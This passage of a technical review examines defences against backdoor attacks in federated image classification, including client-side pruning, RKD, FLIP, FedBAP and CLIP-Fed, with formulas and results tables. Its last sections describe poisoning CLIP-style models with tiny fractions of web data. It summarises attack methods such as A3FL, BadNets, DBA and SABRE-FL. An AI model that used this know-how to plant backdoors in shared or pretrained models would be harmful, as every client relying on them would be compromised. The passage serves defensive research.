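CRFL doesn't compare clients, so skewed data don't lead it to exclude any of them. But the model may be less certain about classes that few clients hold. The votes for those classes would then be closer, so the certified radii would be smaller and noise would be more likely to change the label.

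### Pruning with help from the clients

To prune without clean server data, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, had the server ask the clients which neurons their ordinary inputs leave inactive:

1. Each client runs its own images through the trained model and measures how active each neuron is in the last convolutional layer, which detects visual patterns.
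2. It sends the server a ranking of the neurons, or a vote on whether to keep or delete each one.
3. The server combines these reports and deletes the least active neurons first, until accuracy falls too far.
4. It sets the layer's most extreme weights to zero, in case the backdoor relies on them.

The clients can then retrain the pruned model for a few rounds to recover accuracy, and then the server repeats the last step. Rankings and votes limit a malicious client's influence, because it can't outweigh the others by reporting an enormous number. When 10% of clients were malicious, false rankings hardly affected the defence.

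In the main tests, ten clients each held images from three classes. On Fashion-MNIST, with one malicious client, the defence reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.7% to 1.9%, but main-task accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 82.5%. Retraining brought accuracy back to 86.4%, but the ASR rose to 6.4% because the attacker took part in the retraining. On CIFAR-10, where four clients used a split trigger, the defence reduced the ASR from 87.6% to 13.0%, but it was about 33% after retraining.

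Pruning alone often failed. Wu and colleagues tested 18 pairs of original and target digits on MNIST. Deleting 30 to 40 of the layer's 50 neurons reduced the ASR to below 10% for only five pairs with rankings and seven with votes. They explain that a backdoor can use the same neurons that the model uses for ordinary digits. Setting extreme weights to zero worked by itself in a small network but not in a larger one, where the backdoor could spread over many neurons.

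Skewed data cause a more basic problem, because the server can't distinguish rare honest data from an attack. Suppose only one of ten clients has photos of a rare animal. That client votes to keep the neuron that recognises the animal, and the other nine vote to delete it. A backdoor neuron gets the same one-to-nine vote when only one malicious client votes to keep it.

The rule for when to stop pruning may not protect the rare class either. Wu and colleagues stopped when accuracy fell by more than 1% between two checks, so the model could stop recognising a class that made up 1% of the test images without triggering the rule. Their main tests also used some server data, because they measured accuracy on an evaluation set held by the server. Wu and colleagues suggest that clients could report accuracy on their own data instead. The client with the rare animal would then notice the damage,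 but averaging all the reports could still hide it.

### Distilling several models into one

In knowledge distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of existing ones. Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, use this to combine client models in a method called RKD. The server runs a selected set $E$ of client models on unlabelled images. For each image $x$, it averages their raw class scores $f_i(x)$ and converts the result into target probabilities:

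$$q(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{T|E|}\sum_{i \in E} f_i(x)\right).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability is spread. Average scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% at $T = 1$, but 54%, 26% and 20% at $T = 4$. A higher temperature therefore gives the new model more information about the less likely classes. If $g(x)$ contains its own scores, it learns by minimising

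$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x\sum_c q_c(x)\ln\frac{q_c(x)}{s_c(x)}, \qquad s(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{g(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

A backdoored model usually behaves normally on images without the trigger, so the new model doesn't learn the backdoor from these images. But RKD starts the new model from a combination of the selected client models, which may already contain the backdoor.

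RKD therefore filters clients first. The server measures the cosine similarity between each client's model and the current global model, groups clients with similar values, and keeps the group with the highest average similarity. It then selects the models closest to that group's median. Because of this filtering, RKD only partly avoids judging clients.

Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD with 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. They report an attack success rate below 17% and main-task accuracy above 80%. Their tests included the A3FL attack on CIFAR-10 at a Dirichlet alpha of 0.3.

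Removing parts of RKD showed that the filter provided most of the protection, while distillation mainly helped the model learn from clients with different data. Distillation alone worked reasonably well when 20% of clients were malicious but weakened sharply at 40%. The filter alone still kept the attack success rate low, but accuracy was about 20% lower than with the full method.

The filter can work without an honest majority, but it relies on honest models staying closer to the global model than malicious ones. Zawad and colleagues found that this difference disappears as label skew grows.

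The server also needs many unlabelled images. Alharbi and colleagues used a set separate from the clients' data that amounted to 16% of the total training data. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would be 8,000, compared with FLTrust's 100 labelled examples. The images also have to cover the clients' classes. If the rare animal is missing from the set, distillation does little to preserve the model's ability to recognise it. Even if it is present, models trained without examples of the animal can outvote the one trained with them.

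### Searching for triggers on the clients

In *FLIP* (2022), honest clients search for possible triggers with their own data, as in ARGUS, but use the results to retrain the model instead of rejecting senders. The search has the general form

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\ y'\big)+\lambda\|m\|,$$

where the mask $m$ says which pixels to change, $p$ contains their new values and $y'$ is the suspected target label. The first term falls as the pattern becomes more effective at producing that label, and the second favours small patterns. The client adds the pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them alongside ordinary examples. Its update then teaches the global model to ignore the pattern.

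This approach works with secure aggregation because the server only has to average the updates. It relies on honest clients' data instead of clean server data, and it assumes that the trigger is simple enough to reconstruct.

Molina-Coronado (2024), in *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, also has clients search for triggers, but they use the results only at the end of training. The attackers therefore can't adjust to the repairs while training continues. Each client minimises

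$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{patch}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x',y)\in P}\ell(f(x'),y),$$

where $D$ is its clean dataset and $P$ contains images with the reconstructed triggers and their correct labels.

Searching every combination takes a lot of computation, since ten classes give 90 pairs of original and target labels. Molina-Coronado searches only the most likely target for each original class. In a test with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious, and an alpha of 0.5, the model replacement attack achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.1% on MNIST. Patching reduced the ASR to 6.4% and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 95.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, it reduced the ASR from 98.4% to 0.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

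After patching, the attack success rate was higher on these MNIST clients than on IID clients, where it was 0.6%. The IID test also used 100 clients instead of 20, so skew may not explain the difference. But skew can limit the search for triggers, because a client can only look for those that affect classes it holds. If a backdoor changes only 9s to 1s, clients without any 9s can't find it.

### Making models less dependent on small patches

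*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to locate the trigger without recovering it. Halfway through training, every client searches for the smallest effective mask, and the server averages these into one shared mask. Each client then looks for the pattern inside this mask that most disrupts the model's internal features. In later rounds, clients train on images with these patterns and correct labels, while the server adjusts how much this extra training counts.

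Yan and colleagues tested 100 clients, ten of them malicious, on CIFAR-10 with mild label skew (0.9, where 1 means IID data). The table shows ASR, averaged over the last 20 rounds, followed by main-task accuracy. RLR makes smaller changes to a parameter when clients' updates would move it in opposite directions, which honest clients' updates can also do when their data differ.

| Defence | Fixed patch | Layer-targeted attack | A3FL |
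|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 97.9% / 85.8% | 91.3% / 75.0% | 100% / 86.2% |
| RLR | 70.3% / 79.6% | 3.6% / 65.6% | 97.6% / 78.9% |
| FLAME | 93.4% / 78.0% | 95.6% / 68.8% | 100% / 79.5% |
| FLIP | 4.4% / 86.0% | 8.6% / 74.7% | 100% / 85.8% |
| FedBAP | 1.6% / 90.0% | 2.3% / 78.6% | 2.4% / 89.3% |

FLIP worked well against the first two attacks but failed completely against A3FL, which optimises its trigger to survive attempts to unlearn it. FedBAP stopped all three attacks and was more accurate than FedAvg. Some of the accuracy gain may come from extra training, because once the defence starts, each selected client makes ten passes over its data in every round on top of the usual two.

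The initial search takes even more computation. Every client makes 100 passes for each possible target label, or 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10. Without the defence, an average client takes part in 20 of the 200 rounds and makes 40 passes in total, so the search takes 25 times as many passes as all of its ordinary training. With 100 classes, the search would take 10,000 passes, which may be feasible for a hospital but is unlikely to be feasible for a phone.

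Adjusting the weight of the extra training was essential. Without this step, the attack success rate (ASR) of the fixed-patch attack was 97.3%. Replacing the optimised patterns with random ones raised the ASR only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

Yan and colleagues also adjusted the step size, which controls how quickly this weight can grow, to suit the attack. In tests with larger shares of malicious clients, they used 1.5 against the layer-targeted attack and 3 against A3FL, instead of the usual 1. When 40% of clients used A3FL, the backdoor returned at step sizes below 3, while a step size of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy. The operator of a real server would have to choose the step size without knowing which attack was being used.

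FedBAP still worked against the fixed patch when the skew parameter fell to 0.5, with a small loss of accuracy. More extreme skew could interfere with the mask search. A client accepts a mask if at least 90% of the altered images receive the target label. If 95% of its images already belong to the target class, an empty mask could pass the test, unless the search leaves those images out. The server keeps only pixels whose average mask value is at least 0.5, so the shared mask could miss the trigger if too many clients found empty or unrelated masks. A single small mask also fits poorly with triggers such as sunglasses, whose position changes from image to image.

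### Keeping parameters separate

Clients can also limit how much of the model they share. In Lockdown, a 2023 defence, each client trains only a subset of the parameters. Yan and colleagues describe Lockdown as using these separate subsets to isolate malicious parameters, which it then prunes. Unlike FedBAP, it also reduces computation. It relies on backdoors and honest tasks using different parameters. Clients with rare data may need parameters that few others use, so pruning can harm them if the method treats rarely used parameters as suspicious.

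Personalised federated learning goes further by giving each client its own version of the model. In one common design, clients share the layers that extract features from an image but keep the final classifier private. Each classifier can adapt to its owner's data, and an attacker can't change it directly. As with DoBlock, each client's own labelled examples replace clean server data, so every client needs enough of them to train its classifier.

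Private classifiers don't fully protect against a backdoor in the shared layers. Suppose an honest client's classifier has learned that the features (1, 0) mean "bird" and (0, 1) mean "car". A malicious client trains the shared layers so that a car with the trigger produces (1, 0). The honest classifier then labels the car "bird", although the client trained it only on correctly labelled examples. In *Lurking in the Shadows* (2024), Lyu, Han and colleagues presented stealthy backdoor attacks designed for personalised federated learning.

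Some defences use personalised models to repair the global model. Molina-Coronado describes a 2024 method that aligns the global model with each honest client's personalised model to remove the backdoor. This works only if the personalised models are clean. If they inherit features from backdoored shared layers, aligning the global model with them can preserve the backdoor.

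## How does a vision-language model stand in for clean server data?

A clean server dataset gives the server task examples whose labels no attacker has changed. CLIP-Fed, which Gai and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised that October, replaces these examples with generated images. It also uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, as a reference for how the global model should respond to the generated images. In each round, the server filters the clients' models, averages those it accepts and retrains the result to agree with CLIP.

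### How CLIP classifies images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. Its image encoder and text encoder output feature vectors in the same space. During training, CLIP compares every image in a batch with every text, so a batch of 100 pairs gives 100 true matches and 9,900 mismatches. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true matches and lowers that of the mismatches, a method called contrastive learning.

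The trained model can then classify images without any labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification:

1. Someone writes each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog."
2. The text encoder turns each sentence into a feature vector.
3. The image encoder does the same for the image.
4. CLIP calculates the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, multiplies it by a scaling factor and converts the results into probabilities.

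Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 with the sentence for "dog", 0.25 with "cat" and 0.20 with "car". With a scaling factor of 100, the three classes' probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is above 90% on CIFAR-10, but Radford and colleagues found it weak on satellite photos, medical images and traffic signs.

CLIP is useful to a defence because clients can't change it, however many of them are malicious. It is also unlikely to link a particular attacker's trigger with the target label, unless someone has planted a backdoor in CLIP itself. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats that as a serious risk. Gai and colleagues added triggers to 5% of their test images and plotted the images' features in two dimensions. The triggered images stayed with ordinary images of their own class in CLIP's feature space, but most of them formed a separate cluster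 in the backdoored global model's feature space.

### An earlier method without attackers

CLIP-Fed adapts its training losses from CLIP2FL, a method designed for clients with skewed data (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *CLIP-guided Federated Learning on Heterogeneous and Long-Tailed Data*). In CLIP2FL, each client trains its model to match both the correct labels and CLIP's output probabilities. Clients also send the server an average gradient for each class they hold. The server uses these gradients to construct artificial feature vectors, pulls the vectors towards CLIP's text features for the right classes, and retrains the classifier on them.

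Shi and colleagues tested CLIP2FL on CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, CLIP2FL reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for FedAvg. CReFF, an earlier method that constructs features from gradients without CLIP, reached 70.6%. Across six tests on CIFAR-10-LT and its 100-class counterpart, CLIP2FL beat CReFF by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. CLIP therefore helped with rare classes, but most of the improvement over FedAvg on CIFAR-10-LT came from methods already in CReFF.

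None of these tests included malicious clients, and CLIP2FL would be hard to use as a defence. An attacker could ignore the instruction to learn from CLIP, or send false gradients that the server would use to construct its features. CLIP-Fed moves all the CLIP training to the server and replaces the constructed features with images that don't depend on clients. This also means that clients don't have to run CLIP.

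### Generating the server's images

The server starts with the class names. A multimodal language model, which handles both text and images, expands each name into varied descriptions, such as a little plane under heavy clouds or a frog half hidden in foliage. These descriptions guide image generation, and each image's label is the class name in its description. The server then resizes the images and adjusts their pixel values to match the statistics of the task's dataset. Those statistics are public for CIFAR-10, but in a private federation the clients might have to supply them.

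A small root dataset sampled at random may contain no examples of a rare class. Generation solves this problem if the server's operator knows that the class exists, because the server can then generate as many images of it as needed. Generation helps less with domain skew. An operator who doesn't know that some clients take photos at night has no reason to request night-time images, and an unusual medical condition may be hard to describe or generate accurately.

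### Adding noise that resembles a trigger

Clean images don't contain the attacker's trigger, so a backdoored model may already classify them correctly. CLIP-Fed therefore adds noise that is meant to affect the model somewhat as a trigger would:

1. The server puts a visible trigger of its own on a clean image.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform to both versions. This describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies).
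3. It divides the frequencies into $K$ bands. The outer edge of band $k$ lies at $1/2^{K-k}$ of the distance from the lowest frequency to the highest. With four bands, the edges are at 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.
4. It finds the band in which the two versions differ most, measured by their mean squared difference.
5. It adds random noise to that band of the clean image, converts the result back into pixels and keeps the original label.

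In Gai and colleagues' example, the seventh band differed most. The noise was hard to see, and the image's class was still clear. Training on such images should teach the global model to ignore disturbances in that band.

The choice of band depends on the trigger the server tries. Because the transform is linear, subtracting one version's frequencies from the other's leaves exactly the frequencies of the change the trigger made. A small patch with sharp edges affects a wide range of frequencies, including fine detail, while a faint tint across the whole image affects mostly low ones. So the server has to guess the kind of trigger, but doesn't need to know the exact one. Gai and colleagues measured how the noise changed the images but didn't test the defence without the noise, so the noise's effect on the attack success rate (ASR) is unknown.

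### Filtering the clients first

Before any retraining, the server filters the clients' models much as FLAME does. Distances between models with millions of parameters can be unreliable, so the server first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the models differ most and describes each model by its position along them. This leaves far fewer numbers to compare. The server then uses HDBSCAN to look for a cluster with at least half of the clients' models. It averages the models in that cluster, weighted by the size of each client's dataset, and ignores the rest.

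This step still assumes that most clients are honest and that their models form a group. PCA may even make skew a bigger problem. If honest clients hold very different classes, the directions of greatest variation may mostly reflect those classes, and PCA may discard the smaller changes that carry the backdoor. Gai and colleagues accept that some malicious models may get through, and rely on the next two steps to remove what those models leave in the global model.

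### Aligning the features with CLIP's

The global model consists of a feature extractor and a classifier. As in the earlier example with private classifiers, backdoor training can make the extractor produce bird-like features for car images that contain the trigger. It can also shift the class prototypes (the average feature vector of each class), because the target class now includes triggered images from other classes.

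To correct the extractor, the server trains it on two contrastive losses for every image $i$. If the image belongs to class $c$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{(1)} = -\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, e_c^I)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq c}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, e_k)/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_i^{(2)} = -\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, e_c^T)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq c}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, e_k^T)/\tau)}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the extractor's feature vector for the image and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. CLIP's image encoder outputs $e_c^I$ for class $c$, and its text encoder outputs $e_c^T$ for the class name. The extractor's own prototype for another class $k$ is $e_k$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the losses. The first loss pulls the image's features towards CLIP's image features and pushes them away from the extractor's prototypes for other classes. The second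 does the same with CLIP's text features. The server sums both losses over all its images.

Suppose there are three classes and $\tau = 0.5$. The extractor's features for a car have a similarity of 0.2 with CLIP's text features for "car", 0.6 with "bird" and 0.1 with "truck". The second loss is then

$$-\frac{0.2}{0.5} + \ln\left(e^{0.6/0.5} + e^{0.1/0.5}\right) = 1.11.$$

If training raises the similarity with "car" to 0.7 and lowers the one with "bird" to 0.2, the loss falls to −0.40.

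Most contrastive losses can't fall below zero, because the correct pair also appears in the denominator. CLIP-Fed's formulas leave that pair out, and so does CLIP2FL's. The loss therefore pulls an image's features towards CLIP's equally strongly, however close they already are.

Gai and colleagues also don't describe how they make the two models' feature vectors the same length, which anyone reproducing the method would need to know. In the main tests, CLIP's vectors have 768 entries, but a standard ResNet-18 produces vectors with 512, and cosine similarity requires vectors of equal length.

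### Learning from CLIP's outputs

Correcting the features may not be enough, because the classifier can still link some of them to the target label. The server therefore also trains the global model on its final outputs, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{kt} = -\ln p_y + \beta\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the global model's probability for class $c$, $q_c$ is CLIP's, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term, cross-entropy, is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the distillation loss that RKD uses, but here the teacher is a public model instead of the clients' own models. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

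The table shows the loss for a generated image of a car. CLIP assigns this image probabilities of 90% for "car", 5% for "bird" and 5% for "truck".

| Global model | Car | Bird | Truck | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.20 | 0.830 |
| After retraining, close to CLIP | 88% | 6% | 6% | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| After retraining, still leaning towards "bird" | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.13 | 0.031 |

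Cross-entropy is the same for the last two models, because both give "car" a probability of 88%. KL divergence is higher for the model that still leans towards "bird", which is useful if "bird" is the target label. The difference in this example is small, though, and cross-entropy accounts for most of the improvement over the first row. Minimising cross-entropy is ordinary fine-tuning on clean labelled images, except that the images are generated, and it doesn't involve CLIP.

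### How well CLIP-Fed worked

Gai and colleagues simulated 100 clients training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10-LT or CIFAR-100, with a pathological split of the data. They tested BadNets, the split-trigger attack DBA, and two layer-targeted attacks, LayerAttack and AFA. AFA also flips values in the targeted layers to get past defences that compare signs. They compared their method with other defences, including FLAME, FLTrust, FoolsGold and FEDCPA, which compares clients by their most critical parameters.

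The ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 was 2.77% under CLIP-Fed, 3.55% under FLAME, 38.37% under FEDCPA and 84.78% under FLTrust. The table shows main-task accuracy (MA) and ASR, averaged over the four attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: MA / ASR | CIFAR-10-LT: MA / ASR | CIFAR-100: MA / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.5% / 55.0% | 71.4% / 43.4% | 44.3% / 53.7% |
| FLAME | 72.3% / 3.6% | 68.6% / 5.4% | 44.2% / 10.3% |
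| FEDCPA | 77.7% / 19.8% | 72.0% / 3.8% | 48.3% / 0.9% |
| CLIP-Fed | 80.2% / 1.6% | 72.5% / 2.5% | 45.3% / 0.3% |

CLIP-Fed had the lowest attack success rate in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. On CIFAR-10 it was also more accurate on average than undefended FedAvg, which is unusual for a defence that rejects clients.

The abstract reports that, compared with "state-of-the-art methods", CLIP-Fed lowered the ASR by 2.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.35 on CIFAR-10-LT, and raised accuracy by 7.92 and 0.48 points. The baseline is FLAME on CIFAR-10 and FEDCPA on CIFAR-10-LT. Gai and colleagues reasonably chose the method with the lower ASR in each case, but as a result the largest number in the abstract, 7.92, mostly reflects how much accuracy FLAME lost on CIFAR-10. Compared with FEDCPA on CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed lowered the ASR by much more, 18.2 points, but raised accuracy by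 only 2.5 points.

On CIFAR-100, which the abstract doesn't mention, FEDCPA was more accurate than CLIP-Fed against every attack, by 3.0 points on average. The attack success rate was 0.6 points lower with CLIP-Fed. Based on these results, FEDCPA would be the better choice for many purposes.

### Small differences in attack success rate

Some of the differences in ASR are too small to say much about backdoors. A model without a backdoor also gives triggered images the target label now and then, simply by mistake. If its errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, this happens at a rate of

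$$\frac{1-\mathrm{MA}}{C-1},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes.

In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, FLAME's accuracy was 70.75%, so ordinary errors alone would give an ASR of about 3.3%, compared with the measured 3.55%. CLIP-Fed's accuracy was 81.50%, which would give about 2.1%, compared with the measured 2.77%. Both defences appear to have removed nearly all of the backdoor, and the gap between their ASRs could come entirely from FLAME's lower accuracy on ordinary images. FEDCPA's ASR of 38.37% is far too high for ordinary errors to explain.

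The formula is only a rough guide because real errors aren't spread evenly. Under LayerAttack on CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed's ASR was 0.19%, far below the 2.6% that ordinary errors would suggest. The retrained model may predict the target label too rarely, which would also make it miss genuine examples of that class. Under this attack, CLIP-Fed was 1.5 to 2.6 points less accurate than FedAvg on all three datasets. Per-class accuracy would show whether the target class accounts for this drop, but Gai and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

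In half of the tests, a defence also had little to stop, because the two layer-targeted attacks reached ASRs of only 10% to 18% without one.

### More malicious clients

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from tests with more attackers. The table shows MA and ASR against BadNets on CIFAR-10-LT.

| Malicious clients | FedAvg | FLAME | FEDCPA | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.2% / 89.7% | 69.1% / 5.2% | 70.2% / 5.5% | 73.7% / 4.5% |
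| 30% | 70.6% / 89.8% | 67.4% / 8.2% | 69.6% / 90.2% | 72.4% / 4.7% |
| 40% | 68.0% / 97.6% | 66.5% / 10.6% | 67.0% / 96.5% | 72.2% / 4.9% |

FEDCPA collapsed as the share of attackers rose from 20% to 30%. At 40%, FLAME's attack success rate (ASR) was 10.59%, well above the 3.7% that ordinary errors would produce, so part of the backdoor had survived. CLIP-Fed's ASR was 4.93%, against 3.1% expected from ordinary errors. The filter is more likely to accept some attackers when there are more of them, and retraining is the obvious explanation for why this did CLIP-Fed so little damage.

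These tests don't include cases where most clients are malicious. In those cases, the filter's assumption fails, and its largest cluster may consist mostly of attackers. The retraining step doesn't depend on an honest majority, so it might still remove the backdoor, but Gai and colleagues didn't test this.

### Varying the skew and the trigger

Gai and colleagues also tested BadNets at three "degrees of Non-IID": 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. On CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed's ASR was 2.2%, 2.8% and 0.9%, compared with 96% to 97% without a defence. On CIFAR-100, CLIP-Fed's ASR was below 0.8% at all three settings. They explain that skew mainly interferes with the filter, whereas retraining happens after aggregation and doesn't depend on how the clients differ.

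That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Gai and colleagues never define the degree of non-IID or explain how it relates to the pathological split, so readers can't compare it with a Dirichlet alpha. Higher degrees probably mean more skew, since CLIP-Fed's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.4% at 0.2 to 78.2% at 0.6. Without a defence, accuracy fell by only about one point over the same range. CLIP-Fed's larger drop would be consistent with its filter rejecting more honest clients as skew increases, but Gai and colleagues don't report the filter's false-positive rate. They also ran no other defence in this test, so it doesn't show that CLIP-Fed handles skew better than other defences.

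A further test on CIFAR-10-LT used triggers ranging from one pixel to a four-by-four block and poisoned 60%, 80% or 100% of the malicious clients' data. ASR stayed between 2.2% and 5.4% with CLIP-Fed, compared with 11.7% to 96.1% without a defence. The paper calls these attacks adaptive because an attacker might choose a smaller trigger to escape detection or a larger one to strengthen the backdoor. However, none of the attackers used any knowledge of CLIP-Fed.

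A malicious client with such knowledge could also simulate the server's retraining on its own computer and search for a backdoor that survives it, because CLIP is public and anyone who knows the class names can generate similar images. The tests also left out attacks that optimise the trigger, such as A3FL, which defeated FLIP's attempt to unlearn backdoors.

### Which part does the work?

Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed's components by removing either the feature alignment or the knowledge distillation. On CIFAR-10, the full method had an ASR of 1.5%, averaged over the four attacks, and an average accuracy of 80.3%. These were 4.8% and 76.0% without feature alignment, and 5.3% and 74.5% without distillation. Each component therefore raised accuracy by more percentage points than it lowered the ASR. On CIFAR-100, removing either one made little difference, and the ASR stayed below 0.7%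 against every attack.

With either component removed, the ASR never exceeded 8.9% on any dataset, compared with 80% to 97% for BadNets without a defence. Either component alone may be enough to remove most of the backdoor, or the reduction may come from something both reduced versions kept, such as the filter. FLAME, which combines a similar filter with clipping and noise, lowered the BadNets ASR to 3.55% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 38.0% on CIFAR-100, so a filter of this kind isn't always sufficient.

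Three further tests would show whether CLIP really takes the place of clean server data:

- **Retraining without CLIP.** The server would fine-tune the global model on the generated images and their labels, using cross-entropy alone. If this worked equally well, the image generator would be the real substitute for a clean dataset, and CLIP would be optional.
- **Retraining without the filter.** If the backdoor still disappeared, the defence would no longer need an honest majority or exclude clients with unusual data. The server would also not have to see individual models, so it could use secure aggregation.
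- **Training without clients.** The server would train a ResNet-18 from scratch on the generated images and CLIP's outputs.

The last test matters because CLIP alone is over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, while CLIP-Fed's global model reached at most 82.4%, so the server already had a better classifier than the federation produced. A ResNet-18 might still be useful because it is much smaller and needs less compute to run, but the server could perhaps have trained one without involving any clients or attackers. Cao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for FLTrust and found that training on the server's 100 examples alone gave a far worse model. Without a similar comparison for CLIP-Fed, it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from the clients' data.

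A related test used three versions of CLIP on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed above 80% with all three, so the defence doesn't seem to need the largest version. In the text, the ASR is below 2% for every version, but in the main results it is 2.77% against BadNets with the largest one.

### Generated server data without CLIP

Other researchers have used artificial or mismatched server data without a vision-language model. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the server poor data. For EMNIST, they generated 900 images of letters and digits in a cursive font at five angles and four sizes. Many EMNIST classes contain both capital and small letters, but the server had only one form of each. For CIFAR-10, the server had 900 photos from another collection, STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class.

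The server uses these images both to filter clients and to train the global model. One of the two filters they propose gives client $i$ the score

$$-\langle\Delta_i, \nabla f_0\rangle - \rho\,\|\Delta_i\|^2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the client's update, $f_0$ is the loss on the server's images and $\rho$ sets the penalty for long updates. The score estimates how much the update would improve the model on the server's images. If $\nabla f_0 = (-1, 0)$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the update (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.45. Multiplying it by ten lowers the score to 0, even though the direction is the same. The server rejects a fixed share of clients with the lowest scores, takes the geometric median of the rest, limits its length and then trains the result on its own images for a few steps.

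Mai and colleagues argue that imperfect server data can help as long as it differs less from the clients' combined data than the clients' datasets differ from one another. By that reasoning, it becomes relatively more useful as the clients' data grow more skewed. They report large gains in accuracy on non-IID data, in some cases with more than half of the clients malicious. The server acts as an additional honest participant in every round, which partly makes up for the shortage of honest clients.

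However, their attackers reversed the signs of their updates or changed labels, and none planted a backdoor. An update that trains the main task properly and adds a backdoor could score well, for the same reason that FLTrust gives such updates a high trust score. Generating images from text also has a practical advantage here, since CLIP-Fed's server could request the missing frog images.

*DART* (2025) uses BigGAN, an image generator, when the server has no suitable real data. Training the global model on the generated images raised its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photos by 4.8 percentage points. This shows that generated images can make a federated model more robust, but not that they remove backdoors, because the corruptions were accidental damage rather than triggers. A class-specific generator such as BigGAN also needs labelled training images of each class, which someone must have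 already collected.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) uses no outside model. The server records how the global model changes during training, constructs a synthetic dataset from this record, and uses the dataset to detect malicious clients. The dataset can reflect the clients' own task, even if no public generator can produce data for it. But malicious clients may already have influenced the recorded changes, and the synthetic data could inherit some of that influence.

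### Defending CLIP itself

In CLIP-Fed, CLIP stays fixed on the server while clients train a separate model. In federated prompt learning, clients adapt CLIP together. They leave its encoders unchanged and train only the prompt, a short sequence of numbers that replaces wording such as "a photo of a". Sending only the prompt requires far less communication than sending a whole model.

*SABRE-FL* is the first study of backdoors in this setting. Malicious clients add faint, optimised noise to their training images, and the shared prompt then causes the model to mislabel images with that noise, while accuracy on clean images stays high. The encoders never change, so the attack works through the prompt alone. The proposed defence filters out poisoned prompt updates before aggregation, so the server is again deciding which clients to trust.

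## What must be trusted when a pretrained model guides the defence?

With CLIP-Fed, the server doesn't have to collect clean examples, but its operator has to trust CLIP and the image generator, both of which someone else trained. Malicious clients can't change either model, but anyone who tampers with CLIP's training data or the generator's output could affect every client at once. Even an untampered model may have learned too little about the task to guide the defence well.

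### Poisoned image-text models

CLIP-style models learn from web images and captions that nobody has checked by hand. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed that an attacker would need to control very little of that data. They trained such models on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of three million captioned images. With 0.01% of the set poisoned, about 300 images, a patch trigger reached an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification, with no significant loss of ordinary accuracy. The same share of CLIP's 400 million training pairs would be 40,000 pairs.

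Attacks have improved since then. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of almost 100% at the same 0.01% poisoning rate. The paper also identifies an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M dataset, and a popular model from the open-source project OpenCLIP had learned it. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence for models of this kind, had assumed that its copy of CC3M was clean.

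Poisoned images are fairly easy to find for someone who has the training data, because they lie in sparse regions of the model's feature space. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues use is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $N_k(q)$ contains the $k$ images nearest to image $q$, and $d_k$ is an image's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for one image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the image scores 2, which marks it as a likely outlier. Checking a dataset the size of CC3M takes 15 minutes on four data-centre GPUs. But a server that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the training data, so it can't run this check.

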